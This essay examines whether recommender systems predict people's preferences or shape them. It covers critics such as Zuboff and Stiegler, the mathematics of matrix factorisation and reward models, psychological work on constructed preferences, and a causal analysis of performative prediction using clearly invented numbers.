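# Do recommender systems predict preferences or form them before people are aware of them?

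## The claim, and what recommender systems and reward models compute

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person using data about that person and others. Music and video services, online shops and social networks use these systems, and much of what they recommend is new to the user. Suppose a music service makes a playlist for a listener, and the fourth song is by a band she has never heard of. She plays it again later that day, and within a week she is recommending it to friends. The service had ranked the song near the top for her before she knew it existed.

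Some writers conclude that the system formed her preference before she was aware of it. That conclusion combines three claims that need quite different evidence.

On the *prediction reading*, the system predicted a preference she already had, which the song happened to satisfy. This reading requires latent preferences, which are standing dispositions that a person has without being aware of them. On the *identity reading*, the system's internal score for her and that song was itself the preference, so the preference existed on a server first. On the *causal reading*, the system caused the preference, and she would not have had it without the recommendation.

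"Brought about" could still mean several things. The service exposed her to the song, meaning that it brought the song to her attention by playing it. Nobody doubts that recommender systems do this. A caption telling her that fans of her favourite band love the song would also inform her, meaning that it would change what she believes about the song but not her tastes. Critics of recommender systems usually have in mind a stronger effect called shaping, which is changing how much a person likes an item or kind of item, beyond what exposing and informing explain.

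### Who makes the claim, and in which reading

Popular accounts tend to start by claiming that algorithms predict what people want and end by suggesting that they cause it. In *The algorithm knows what you want before you do*, an opinion piece in ThePrint, the school student Amaira Vadhera describes an Instagram feed that keeps getting things right, down to a song the user had been meaning to find. Both the title and this example describe prediction. Vadhera later asks where prediction stops and influence begins, and suggests that a system need only know people well enough to make its next choice feel like their own. The link between the two is commercial, because platforms earn money from attention and so have reason to find out what holds it. Vadhera expressly rejects the idea that algorithms control people like puppets.

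In a Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argues that firms have an economic reason to move from predicting behaviour to causing it. In Zuboff's account, firms turn records of private experience into "prediction products" and sell them to businesses that want to know what people will do. Buyers pay for certainty, so firms compete to predict better. At some point more data isn't enough, and firms start intervening in the behaviour they are trying to predict. *Surveil and Predict*, a review of Zuboff's work in La Vie des idées, summarises this as the idea that the surest way to predict the future is to create it, and gives the example of Pokémon Go, a phone game that encourages players to go to particular places.

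This causal claim is about behaviour. A player who walks to a café because the game has put a creature there does not come to like the café just by going. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applies Zuboff's argument to preferences and treats it as a hypothesis. If firms gain from predictable customers, it should have become harder over the years for Amazon's customers to change their tastes in books. Rystrøm's measure is the sum of a reader's ratings in a category between a period of unusually high interest and one of unusually low interest. It rose between 1998 and 2018 among the 50,626 users for whom Rystrøm could analyse it, out of about 15 million in the data. The study had no comparison group without recommendations, so the rise alone does not show what caused it.

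The French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler makes a second argument in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, starting from Edmund Husserl's account of how people experience time. A person listening to a melody holds on to the note that has just sounded (primary retention) and can later remember the melody (secondary retention). Stiegler adds tertiary retention, a memory trace kept outside the person, in writing, on a record or in a database. Protention is the expectation of what comes next. Stiegler argues that social networks get people to produce tertiary retentions about themselves, process these far faster than anyone can reflect, and feed the results back so quickly that they alter people's memories, and through them their expectations and behaviour. He calls this remote control of a network's members, one by one, and identifies it with personalisation. His claim is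 causal and reaches further into the mind than Zuboff's, but he derives it from a general theory of technology and offers no measurements of people's expectations before and after the feedback.

Yuk Hui, a philosopher who builds on Stiegler, supplied the missing counterpart, "tertiary protention", which is anticipation that takes place with technical support outside the person. Moriarty-Cole (2023), a thesis, explains it as predictive algorithms producing relations that prepare a person's next experience. Hui describes this as a new faculty. Of all these positions, it is the closest to the identity reading, because it puts the machine's anticipation in the same series as the mind's own. But it stops short of that reading because, as Moriarty-Cole observes, Hui grants the technical system no subjectivity. In a chapter on social memory, Hui's worry about the recommendation systems of Amazon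 and Google is again causal, that automatic processes may leave people's imagination no room to work. Hui also cautions against making the critique total, partly because much of the world is not online.

Anaïs Nony's *Anxiety in the Society of Preemption* (2017) makes the boldest causal claim about preference, because it concerns how desire starts. Nony distinguishes anticipation, which prepares for several possible futures, from preemption, which imposes a single one in the present, and holds that the main target of a society built on preemption is "the genesis of the individual's desire". Nony cites an experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Cornell University altered the newsfeeds of about 600,000 people to see whether the change affected their mood and what they then wrote. The experiment did not test whether the change affected what people wanted, so it supports a weaker claim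 than Nony's.

### What a recommender system computes

Most of these arguments contain little about the computation, which is fairly simple in its classic form. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's response to an item from the responses of people with similar records. Amazon introduced a version in 1998 that recommends items similar to those a customer has already chosen. In the 2014 talk that opens Rouvroy and Stiegler's *The Digital Regime of Truth* (2016), the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy describes a bookshop suggesting a title to a customer because other people who bought the same books also bought that one. The customer, she says, belongs to a community whose members never meet.

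Matrix factorisation is a compact way of doing collaborative filtering. Imagine a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a star rating wherever a user has rated a film. Nearly all the cells are empty. The method gives each user a short list of numbers, called a vector, and gives each film a vector of the same length. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two vectors together number by number, adds up the products, and adds the average rating:

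predicted rating = mean + (user's first number × film's first number) + (user's second number × film's second number)

If the mean rating is 3.5 stars, a user's vector is (1.2, −0.4) and a film's vector is (0.9, 0.5), the predicted rating is 3.5 + (1.2 × 0.9) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 3.5 + 1.08 − 0.20 = 4.38 stars. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per vector, and usually add corrections for generous raters and popular films.

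The program learns the vectors from the ratings alone. It starts with random numbers, compares its predictions with the ratings it has, and gradually adjusts both sets of vectors to reduce the squared errors, with a penalty for extreme values. No one decides what the first number in each vector stands for. An engineer may notice afterwards that films scoring high on it are mostly slow and sad, but the predictions do not depend on that interpretation. Reversing the sign of the first number for every user and every film would leave every prediction unchanged.

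This also explains how a system can predict a user's rating of a film she has never heard of. Her vector reflects the films she has rated, and the film's vector reflects the ratings of people who have seen it. The system multiplies the two vectors to get the prediction, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether she knows of the film.

Current systems differ from the one in the film example in both their inputs and their outputs. Many treat a person's history as an ordered sequence of events (played, skipped, searched, replayed) and train a neural network to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. The network can compute a new summary of the user from recent activity instead of relying on one fixed vector, so the same listener can get different rankings on a Monday morning and a Saturday night. The output is usually a set of probabilities that the listener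 will click, finish or come back, which the company combines into a ranking. These probabilities estimate what the listener will do, whereas the 4.38 in the film example estimated how much someone would like a film. A 90% chance that she will let a song play to the end doesn't necessarily mean she will like it, because people let songs play for many reasons.

### What a reward model computes

Developers of AI systems face a related problem: they want a system to give the answers people prefer, and they cannot ask people about every answer. A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score how much people would prefer one AI output to another. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers then fit the model so that its scores agree with the choices, usually by means of the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton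 Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the first answer scores 1.3 and the second 0.5, the difference is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%, that a rater will prefer the first. If a rater picks the first answer during training, the update moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks the second, it moves them closer together, and by more, because the model had given that choice a lower probability.

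Only the difference between the scores matters, so 101.3 and 100.5 would give the same 69%, and a score on its own does not measure how much anyone likes an answer. Reward models also commonly pool the choices of many raters without recording who made which. The 69% could then mean that about seven raters in ten firmly prefer the first answer, or that every rater wavers between the two. The scores affect users only indirectly, through the answers of a system that its developers have trained to score well.

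### Can a score be a preference?

These computations bear most directly on the identity reading. A preference makes the person who has it reach for one record before another, enjoy it, and feel let down when it is missing. The score of 4.38 does none of this. If the company computes it overnight and never shows her the film, her day goes just as it would have without the computation. The score is a statistic about her, and it has no effect on her until the company uses it to choose something to show her.

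A hidden score can still greatly affect a person's circumstances. Rouvroy mentions an Amazon patent for sending out orders that customers have not yet finalised, and imagines life insurers who search online data for victims of domestic violence in order to price the risk. A victim could lose her cover before she knew that anyone had calculated a score. Both predictions change a person's situation without changing her likes and dislikes. Rouvroy's own complaint in Rouvroy and Stiegler counts against the identity reading, because it is that people are entitled not to have others treat what they might do as something they have already done.

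Scores also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the person. Suppose a thousand strangers watch the film tonight and their ratings lower its first number from 0.9 to 0.5. The prediction for our user falls to 3.5 + 0.60 − 0.20 = 3.90 stars while she is asleep. If the score were her preference, strangers would have changed her taste without any contact with her. She would also have two conflicting preferences about a film she has never heard of if a rival service, using different data, predicted 3.2 stars.

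The best reply comes from philosophers who count some external records as parts of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in a 1998 paper, *The Extended Mind*, which Hui cites. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. On their view, a state can belong to a person even if it is outside the head and the person isn't currently aware of it. They also suggest that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold part of that customer's desires. By the same reasoning, a recommender system's score might hold part of a listener's desires.

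The answer lies in the four conditions that Otto's notebook meets. He always has it with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it automatically, and its entries are there because he once consciously accepted them. The listener cannot look up her vector, and she has never accepted a verdict on a song she has not heard. Her library of saved songs would meet all four conditions, but it contains only songs she already knows she likes. Similarly, the waiter remembers meals the customer has enjoyed. A score for an unknown song is more like the waiter's hunch about a new dish, which may be excellent but is still the waiter's rather than the customer's.

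Clark and Chalmers leave open whether past acceptance is necessary, so a defender of the identity reading could drop that condition. The most favourable case for that reading is then someone who lets autoplay run all day and trusts it completely. Even then, the arrangement gives her only a readiness to hear whatever comes next, and no liking for one song over another until the songs play. If the defender insists that the score is part of her mind, then the preference was hers from the start, partly stored on a company's server, and no outside system formed it before she did.

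## What it means to have a preference one is not aware of

If the score on the server was not the listener's preference, then the view that the recommender predicted her preference implies that she already had it before she had heard of the band. Whether she could have had it depends on what a preference is. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use the word for a pattern of choices, a ranking in someone's mind and a disposition, and the difference matters most for things a person has never encountered.

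### Behaviour, ranking or disposition

On the strictest definition, a preference is only a pattern of choices. This definition goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who showed in 1938 how to derive the standard theory of consumer demand from a rule of consistency. The rule is that a person who chooses one basket of goods when a second is available never chooses the second when the first is available. On this definition, a person who has never had the chance to choose a song has no preference about it, so there is no preference to discover.

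Guala's *Preferences* gives a simple counterexample to this definition. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but thinks Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he likes it better. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences, because people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their desires. In the extreme case, Tony has never heard of Vesuvio. He would still eat elsewhere, and nobody could tell from that choice whether he would like Vesuvio.

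Choices can also mislead in other ways. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of candidates A and B in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer would infer a preference for A, but this person ignores what is in the files and likes whichever is on top. The choices of a listener who always plays the first song on the page would be misleading in much the same way.

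Under the second definition, a preference is a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "this person prefers X to Y". These evaluations extend well beyond actual choices, since people can, as Rubinstein and Salant point out, prefer one season to another or have preferences about what they would do as emperor of Rome. So a person can rank things she has never encountered, provided she can think of them under some description. The listener may rank slow songs with close harmonies above dance tracks, and if a friend describes the band to her, she can place it in that ranking. Until then, she can't think about this particular song, so she can't have ranked it, even if she already has a preference about that kind of song.

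Guala prefers a third definition, on which preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. A disposition is a property that shows itself under certain conditions. A sugar cube is soluble even if it never touches water, and someone could likewise be disposed to choose a song she never hears. Guala leaves open what produces the disposition, and the causes in a committee will be quite different from those in a single person.

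This view and the strict one differ less than they seem to. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences are only a way of redescribing people's dispositions to behave, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena. On that definition, even a behaviourist can talk about what the listener would choose if she heard the song. But the behaviourist gives up the question of whether anything in her explains that choice, and that question is at issue when people ask who formed her preference.

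### Three ways of being unaware

One listener had never considered a song before it appeared in a playlist. Someone who has read two parties' manifestos and still can't decide how to vote knows the options well. He may have no preference yet, or he may have one he hasn't recognised, which is why psychologists have tried to predict how undecided people will decide. A third person plays pop music whenever she is alone in the car but insists that she can't stand it, so she would deny having the preference that guides what she does.

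Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses a more serious example of this last kind, a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal, yet often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel holds that her judgment in the moment differs from what she is generally disposed to do and feel. Her belief is "in-between", so it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. The woman in the car may be in between as well, but she is still the strongest case for a preference that comes before awareness. We have evidence of how she behaves towards the songs in question, whereas evidence about a song that someone has never considered can only come from their behaviour towards other songs.

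People can also feel that they have a preference when they have none. Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, describe a sense that one has a preference, or ought to be able to form one, before seeing any options and without any relevant memory to draw on. They suggest, for example, that someone who remembers choosing hiking boots with confidence may carry the feeling over to a hiking jacket. In their experiments, cues that triggered this feeling made people less likely to choose the middle of three options and more likely to choose an extreme one, as if they were acting on a firm taste. So when the listener says that she has been waiting for a song like this all her life, that is weak evidence that she had the preference before she heard the song.

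### Having a preference and being ready to acquire one

According to the encyclopedia entry *Belief*, an adult has countless beliefs, many as dull as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and only a few can be at the front of the mind at any time. But the philosopher Robert Audi argued in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, that people don't already believe everything they would agree to if asked.

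Someone who knows that Paris is in France believes it even while she is thinking about lunch, and she retrieves the belief when the subject comes up. If she is asked whether Julius Caesar ever rode a bicycle, she says at once that he didn't, but she has probably never thought about it and works out the answer from what she knows about Rome and bicycles. In Audi's terms, she had a dispositional belief about Paris but only a disposition to believe that Caesar never rode a bicycle, until the question led her to form the belief. A dispositional belief shows in what a person says, does and concludes, while a disposition to believe shows when the person acquires the belief.

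A latent preference is likewise different from a readiness to acquire one. A woman might always take the restaurant seat facing the door, and be restless when she can't have it, without ever noticing. When a friend points this out, she recognises it straight away. Her preference is latent, and it has guided her choice of seat for years. Her friend currently sits anywhere, but would develop the same habit after a month as a bodyguard. The friend has only a readiness to acquire the preference.

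The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, offers one way to distinguish having a preference without being aware of it from being someone who would like a thing after encountering it. Ryle held that a belief is a bundle of tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells other people so and agrees when they say it, and we would expect her to keep off the pond. A preference is likewise a bundle of tendencies, including choosing the thing, enjoying it and missing it. A person who would like something after encountering it, but has no other tendencies toward it, lacks most of that bundle.

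Anyone who acquires a preference was, just beforehand, ready to acquire it in the circumstances that followed. This is true of someone who loves a song on first hearing and of someone whom an advertiser wore down over a year. Saying that a listener "was ready to like" a song therefore doesn't help decide whether a recommender system shaped her taste, unless the claim specifies the conditions under which she would come to like it. If one plain hearing would be enough, her liking depends a lot on the tastes she already had, whereas a need for months of repetition and praise would mean it depends a lot on that exposure.

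### The quarrel over dormant preferences

Consumer psychologists have debated nearly the same distinction in different words. By the 1990s, many of them thought that people construct a good part of their preferences when asked for them. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argued in *Constructive consumer choice processes* that people can process only so much information and often have no well-defined preferences, so they construct them using whatever method suits the task.

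The best evidence for this came from gambling. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein began in the late 1960s, one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

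Two bets are each worth nine chips on average, but one is safer and the other has a bigger prize. When players were asked to choose between them, they split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. If a person chooses the safer bet but puts a lower price on it, the two answers can't both reflect a single ranking of the bets.

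Later work traced most of these reversals to the pricing question. People who set a price in money give extra weight to the bet's money amounts, and reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. Slovic repeats a joke from this line of research about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On this view, the research favours the third umpire's position, because it suggests that people form preferences when they are asked for them.

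People probably do construct their preferences between bets when asked to choose, since few have strong feelings about a 2/12 chance of 79 chips. But liking a song involves no arithmetic, so the finding may not extend to music. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, raises a similar objection from within the field. Simonson accepts that context affects choices, but argues that much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, and so rely on whatever comparison is available. Some of the best-known demonstrations also used rather unusual tasks. Simonson proposes that people have inherent preferences as well as constructed ones. Inherent preferences do not depend on context and can lie dormant until a person encounters the right object, which may not exist yet. They matter most when people experience a thing instead of reading about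 it. The pillow in the title is one that Simonson liked immediately.

Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, in *The Synthesis of Preference*, welcomed Simonson's argument but interpreted inherent preferences as dispositions that underlie preferences. Simonson had used the example of the Nintendo Wii, a games console with a remote control that responds to movement. In Kivetz and colleagues' account, buyers had a strong disposition towards lifelike games, and their preference for the remote emerged when they first encountered it, rather than lying dormant beforehand.

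Kivetz and colleagues also found support for Simonson in the evidence for construction. Suppose someone is torn between a large flat far from work and a small one nearby. Adding a third flat, just as far away as the large one but slightly smaller, tends to push people towards the large one. This can only work on people who already prefer more space to less. A model by Amos Tversky and Simonson from 1993, which Kivetz and colleagues cite, gives both sides a place:

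value of an option among these alternatives = its own value + θ × its value in this context

If θ is zero, the other flats have no effect, and their effect grows as θ increases. The equation describes only the moment of choice, so a researcher could estimate an option's own value precisely and still not know whether the person had that value in mind the day before.

Simonson's attraction to the pillow may have come from an existing preference that the shop activated, or from something about the shop that Simonson never noticed. Kivetz and colleagues concede that it is currently difficult to test which of these explains a particular choice, but they consider that forgivable in a new idea.

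In *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), Bettman, Luce and Payne call the notion of an inherent preference unclear. They argue that stability is not evidence against construction, since people can construct a preference and then keep it. They also say that context can affect how much people enjoy something, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. They think researchers would do better to study what makes preferences stable.

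Experiments in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* support the point about stability. Some participants chose from sets that included a decoy like the third flat. This changed how much weight they learned to give the options' different features, and the change persisted in a later choice task without the original decoy. An observer who saw only the later task would have seen a stable preference and might well have assumed it was long-standing.

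In *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, his reply to critics, Simonson argues that a person's dispositions largely determine how much she will like liquorice or chilli before she first tries them, although the context may mask the result. But he also says that dormant preferences are neither conscious nor unconscious, are not stored attitudes, and can change while dormant. If no preference is stored, the person can't retrieve one and has to form it when she encounters the object. By Audi's test, most of what Simonson calls an inherent preference is a readiness to acquire one. That readiness is real and important for predicting what she will like, but it isn't yet a preference for the object.

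### Discovering a taste or settling into one

Economists had a reason to resist the idea that preferences don't exist until people are asked for them, because their theories assume that people have preferences to act on. According to Slovic, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the betting experiments. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, and designed their own study to address them, but the reversals still occurred. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people played repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency.

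Plott's *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) introduced the discovered preference hypothesis, the idea that people have tastes but may not know what they are until they have consumed things. On this view, early choices are full of mistakes, and later ones come closer to what the person really prefers. *Preference Discovery* tested the idea in an online experiment. People learned, with the biases the theory predicted, but made even more errors than it suggested.

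If recommender systems predict preferences that people are not yet aware of, those preferences must already exist. Growing consistency in people's choices is weak evidence that they do. In a market where people lose money by contradicting themselves, their answers will eventually become consistent, even if they made up the first answer on the spot and stuck to it.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how people form preferences in a setting where they were unlikely to have any already. They had 84 students listen to unpleasant bursts of noise that varied in loudness, length and how many points, worth money, the listener earned. In the first twenty trials, one group only read descriptions of the sounds, while another also heard them. A third group chose between pairs in which one option was plainly worse, and a fourth chose between pairs that involved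 real trade-offs. All the students then made 45 choices among ten new sounds and divided 100 points among those sounds to show how much they preferred each.

Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a choice contradicted the final scores. Among students who had heard the sounds without choosing, the rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. It fell significantly in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, and Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing trade-offs settles preferences fastest. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions. A clearer result is that students who had started with easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had started with hard ones, but showed no sign of being more consistent.

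In a second study, Hoeffler and Ariely asked 182 students about products such as microwaves and running shoes. Students who had to choose between two products were afterwards somewhat surer how much each feature mattered than students who had only read about the products, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The students were also answering for the average student, so the result is weak evidence about anyone's own taste.

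The noise experiment is more useful here because we can tell which preferences the students already had. They surely disliked loud noise and liked money before they arrived, but they could hardly have had a rate of exchange between seconds of noise and points. That rate settled during the session. Plott's hypothesis therefore fits their dislike of noise, while the rate of exchange is better explained as a preference they constructed.

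### Chocolate, techno and a playground

Kivetz and colleagues imagine a child who tastes chocolate and broccoli for the first time and prefers the chocolate. If this child already chooses grapes over peas, he has a preference for sweet things and acts on it daily. But until he tastes chocolate, he has only a readiness to prefer it, which one bite is enough to turn into a preference.

Chilli is a harder case for the idea of dormant preferences. Many people who love it disliked the burn at first and came to enjoy it over months of meals. Suppose that a woman who has never tried it would hate the first mouthful and love the twentieth dinner. If her makeup settles both responses in advance, someone who believes in dormant preferences has to say that she has both a dormant dislike and a dormant liking for the same food. It is simpler to say that she is ready to acquire either, under different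 conditions.

It is even less clear whether someone can prefer a style of music that nobody has invented yet. A woman who died in 1910 might have liked techno more than waltzes if she could have heard it. That might also depend on whether she first heard the seventy years of music in between, since people usually learn to hear a new style through older ones. Either way, this supposed preference never affected her choices, and she didn't miss techno. If she went out of her way to hear military drummers, she did have a preference for a strong beat, and a shrewd observer could have used that to predict something about how she would respond to techno.

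A couple with a small daughter tell an estate agent that they want three bedrooms, a garden and a short commute. The agent shows them a house opposite a playground. Looking out of the window, they realise that a playground matters to them so much that they would give up the garden for it. The word "realise" suggests that it mattered all along, and it may have. Perhaps they had been taking their daughter across town to a playground every Saturday, and had left earlier viewings dissatisfied without knowing why. If so, they already had a latent preference for living near a playground, and the viewing made them aware of it.

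The couple might have said the same thing for other reasons. Suppose they wanted their daughter to have friends nearby but had never connected this with playgrounds. Then the visit showed them a way to get something they already wanted, and a house next to a busy nursery might have done as well. Or suppose they had never cared either way, and a sunny afternoon, the sound of children laughing and a few warm words from the agent made them want a playground nearby on the spot. In each case, they would tell their friends that they hadn't known what they wanted until they saw it. We could tell the cases apart only by knowing about the couple's past or what they would accept instead.

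### When showing the item creates the preference

The afternoon at the window illustrates a general difficulty with dispositions. Philosophers once hoped to define a disposition by a simple conditional. For example, a wire is live if a current would flow into any conductor that touched it. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), C. B. Martin described a device, the electro-fink, that is a counterexample to this definition. It is connected to a dead wire, senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire, and instantly makes the wire live. A current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead. Touching the wire can't show whether it was already live, because the device would make it live anyway. Philosophers call a disposition finkish when the conditions for testing it would also add or remove it.

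"She would like the song if the service played it to her" can be true in the same two ways. It may be true because of tastes she already has, or because hearing the song in a playlist she trusts, and again on the way home, would give her the taste. In both cases, playing her the song leads her to like it.

David Lewis proposed a repair in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). Roughly, an object has a disposition if, before the test, it has some property that would join with the test to cause the response if the object kept that property throughout. The dead wire fails this condition because no current would flow if it kept the properties that make it dead. For the listener, the corresponding question is whether she would enjoy the song if her tastes stayed as they were when it began. This is the right question, but it is harder to answer for a person than for a wire. Martin's device is separate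 from the wire and can be unplugged, whereas a tendency to grow fond of whatever one hears often is part of the listener and is present in every test.

Something can respond to a test as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis's example is a polystyrene plate, which is not fragile but makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone who hates polystyrene hears the sound, rushes in and tears the plate apart, so the plate breaks after being struck, as a fragile one would. Philosophers call this a mimic, and music services record many similar cases. A listener may replay a song because her new boyfriend loves it, or let it run because her hands are covered in flour. The log then shows the behaviour of someone who likes the song, though she may not like it even after playing it.

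A preference can also exist without showing, just as a glass is still fragile when packing material stops it from breaking. A listener may not enjoy a song that would have suited her perfectly if she first hears it at the dentist's. This is the masking that Simonson had in mind. So neither a failed recommendation nor a successful one proves whether the taste was already there.

### Which preferences can come before awareness

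If preferences are patterns of choice, nobody can have one about a song she has never had the chance to choose. But a woman who denies liking pop can have a preference for it without being aware of it if she has been choosing it in the car for years. If preferences are rankings in the mind, a listener can have them about kinds of things, and about particular things under a description, but she can't rank a particular song until she has some way of thinking about it. The dispositional view is the broadest, and it is too broad if any true statement about what she would like counts as a preference. It must also require that the disposition was already affecting her life.

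Under that condition, the listener may well have had a latent preference for the kind of song the band plays, visible for years in what she replayed and skipped. But before the fourth song on the playlist began, she had at most a readiness to like it.

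## Why an accurate prediction does not show who formed the preference

People who conclude that the music service formed the listener's preference usually rely on something like this argument:

1. The system predicted that she would like the song before she was aware of liking it.
2. The prediction came true.
3. So the system formed her preference.

Both premises of this argument from accuracy can be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose the service stores its prediction but, because of a licensing dispute, never plays her the song. A month later she hears it at a friend's house and loves it. The prediction was correct, but the service did nothing that could have affected her. The argument needs a further premise, that she would not have come to like the song without the service, and the accuracy of the prediction does not support that premise.

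An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the system merely found a preference she already had. Suppose the service predicts that she will like a rather dull song, then plays it every morning for six weeks between songs she loves, until she is fond of it. This prediction came true too, but partly because of what the service did after making it.

An accurate prediction tells us what happened. Who formed the preference depends on what would have happened otherwise.

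### Predicting, exposing, informing and shaping

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes, which are the results that would follow under different conditions, even though only one set of conditions ever occurs. Let L(h, b, s) be how much a listener would like a song a week from now, where:

- h is 1 if the service plays her the song and 0 if it doesn't
- b is what she believes about the song
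- s is everything else in the way the service treats her, such as how often it repeats the song and what it has played her over the past year

This notation gives exact versions of exposing, informing and shaping, and separates them from predicting:

- Predicting produces a number in advance, which is accurate if it is close to L under the conditions that actually occur. If the prediction is sealed, meaning that the service records it before she meets the song and keeps it from her, the difference it makes to L is zero.
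- Exposing makes the difference L(1, b, s) − L(0, b, s), between her liking if the service plays her the song and her liking if it doesn't.
- Informing makes the difference L(1, b′, s) − L(1, b, s), where b′ is a new belief about the song and her tastes stay the same.
- Shaping makes the difference L(1, b, s′) − L(1, b, s), where s′ is a different way of treating her. She hears the same song and believes the same things about it, but likes it more or less.

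If she would soon have heard the song on the radio anyway, L(0, b, s) is above zero, so the effect of exposing is smaller than it looks. A single action can also have several effects. A caption praising the song both informs and shapes if it changes her beliefs about the song and also puts her in a mood to enjoy it.

Checking a prediction gives us one value of L, for the conditions that occurred. Exposing, informing and shaping are each a difference between two values of L, at least one of which is for conditions that did not occur. So we can't measure any of them from a prediction without a comparison, however accurate the prediction is.

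### An invented example

Suppose a service picks 100 people who it predicts will like a certain song. A researcher also picks 100 people at random. All the numbers here are invented:

| Listeners | How they hear the song | Number who like it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people the system picked | Without a label | 70 |
| The same 100 people | With a "match" label | 78 |
| 100 people picked at random | Without a label | 30 |

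A person can hear a song for the first time only once, so a real researcher would have to divide the system's picks at random between the two conditions. In an invented example, we can suppose that we know how the same people would respond in both conditions.

The first gap is the 40 points between the system's picks and the random group. Both groups heard the song under the same condition, without a label, so the gap measures how well the system finds people who will like the song when they hear it, not the effect of the label or anything else the system did that day. It could still include effects of what the system did earlier. If the people it picked had spent the past year listening to its playlists of similar songs, those playlists might have given some of them the taste that the system then detected.

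The second gap is the 8 points between hearing the song with the label and hearing it without. Both figures are for the same people, so the label caused the gap. The example doesn't show whether the label informed them, perhaps by suggesting that the song deserved a patient hearing, or shaped their enjoyment directly. It also doesn't show how many people the label affected, since it could have won over 8 and put off nobody, or won over 14 and put off 6.

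A company that labels all its recommendations would see only the 78. If it compared that with the 30, it might attribute the 48-point difference to its predictions, when 8 of those points came from telling people about the predictions.

All three numbers describe people who have heard the song, so neither gap shows whether anyone's liking existed before the first hearing. Some of the 70 may already have had a latent preference for that kind of song, and others may have had no leaning towards it until the second chorus. Both groups say they like the song, so they appear in the table as a single number.

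### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose the label in the example reads "78% match". 78 of the 100 people then like the song, so the prediction is exactly right. But if the service had hidden the same prediction, only 70 would have liked the song, and the prediction would have been eight points too high.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyzed mathematically how predictions can influence their own outcomes. One of their examples is a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the numbers that define a predictive model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when someone uses that model. This distribution depends on θ, whereas in ordinary machine learning it is the same for every model. They interpret D(θ) causally, as what would happen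 if someone set the model to θ.

They call a model θₛ performatively stable if it meets this condition:

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], when Z comes from D(θₛ)

Z is a case (a person's features and the outcome), ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. A model is stable if, in the world that results from using it, no other model would have predicted better. The comparison uses data that the stable model helped to produce.

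Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a song, again with invented numbers. If the service displayed no predictions, 70% of folk fans and 30% of other listeners would like the song. When it displays a prediction, the share who like the song shifts from those figures by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%.

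The service first learns to predict that 70% of folk fans and 30% of other listeners will like the song. When it displays these predictions, 74% and 26% do. It retrains on the new data and displays 74% and 26%, which moves the results to 74.8% and 25.2%. After a few more rounds, the predictions and the results both settle at 75% and 25%. An auditor would find both predictions exactly right, even though displaying predictions raised the share of folk fans who like the song from 70% to 75% and lowered the share of other listeners who do from 30% to 25%.

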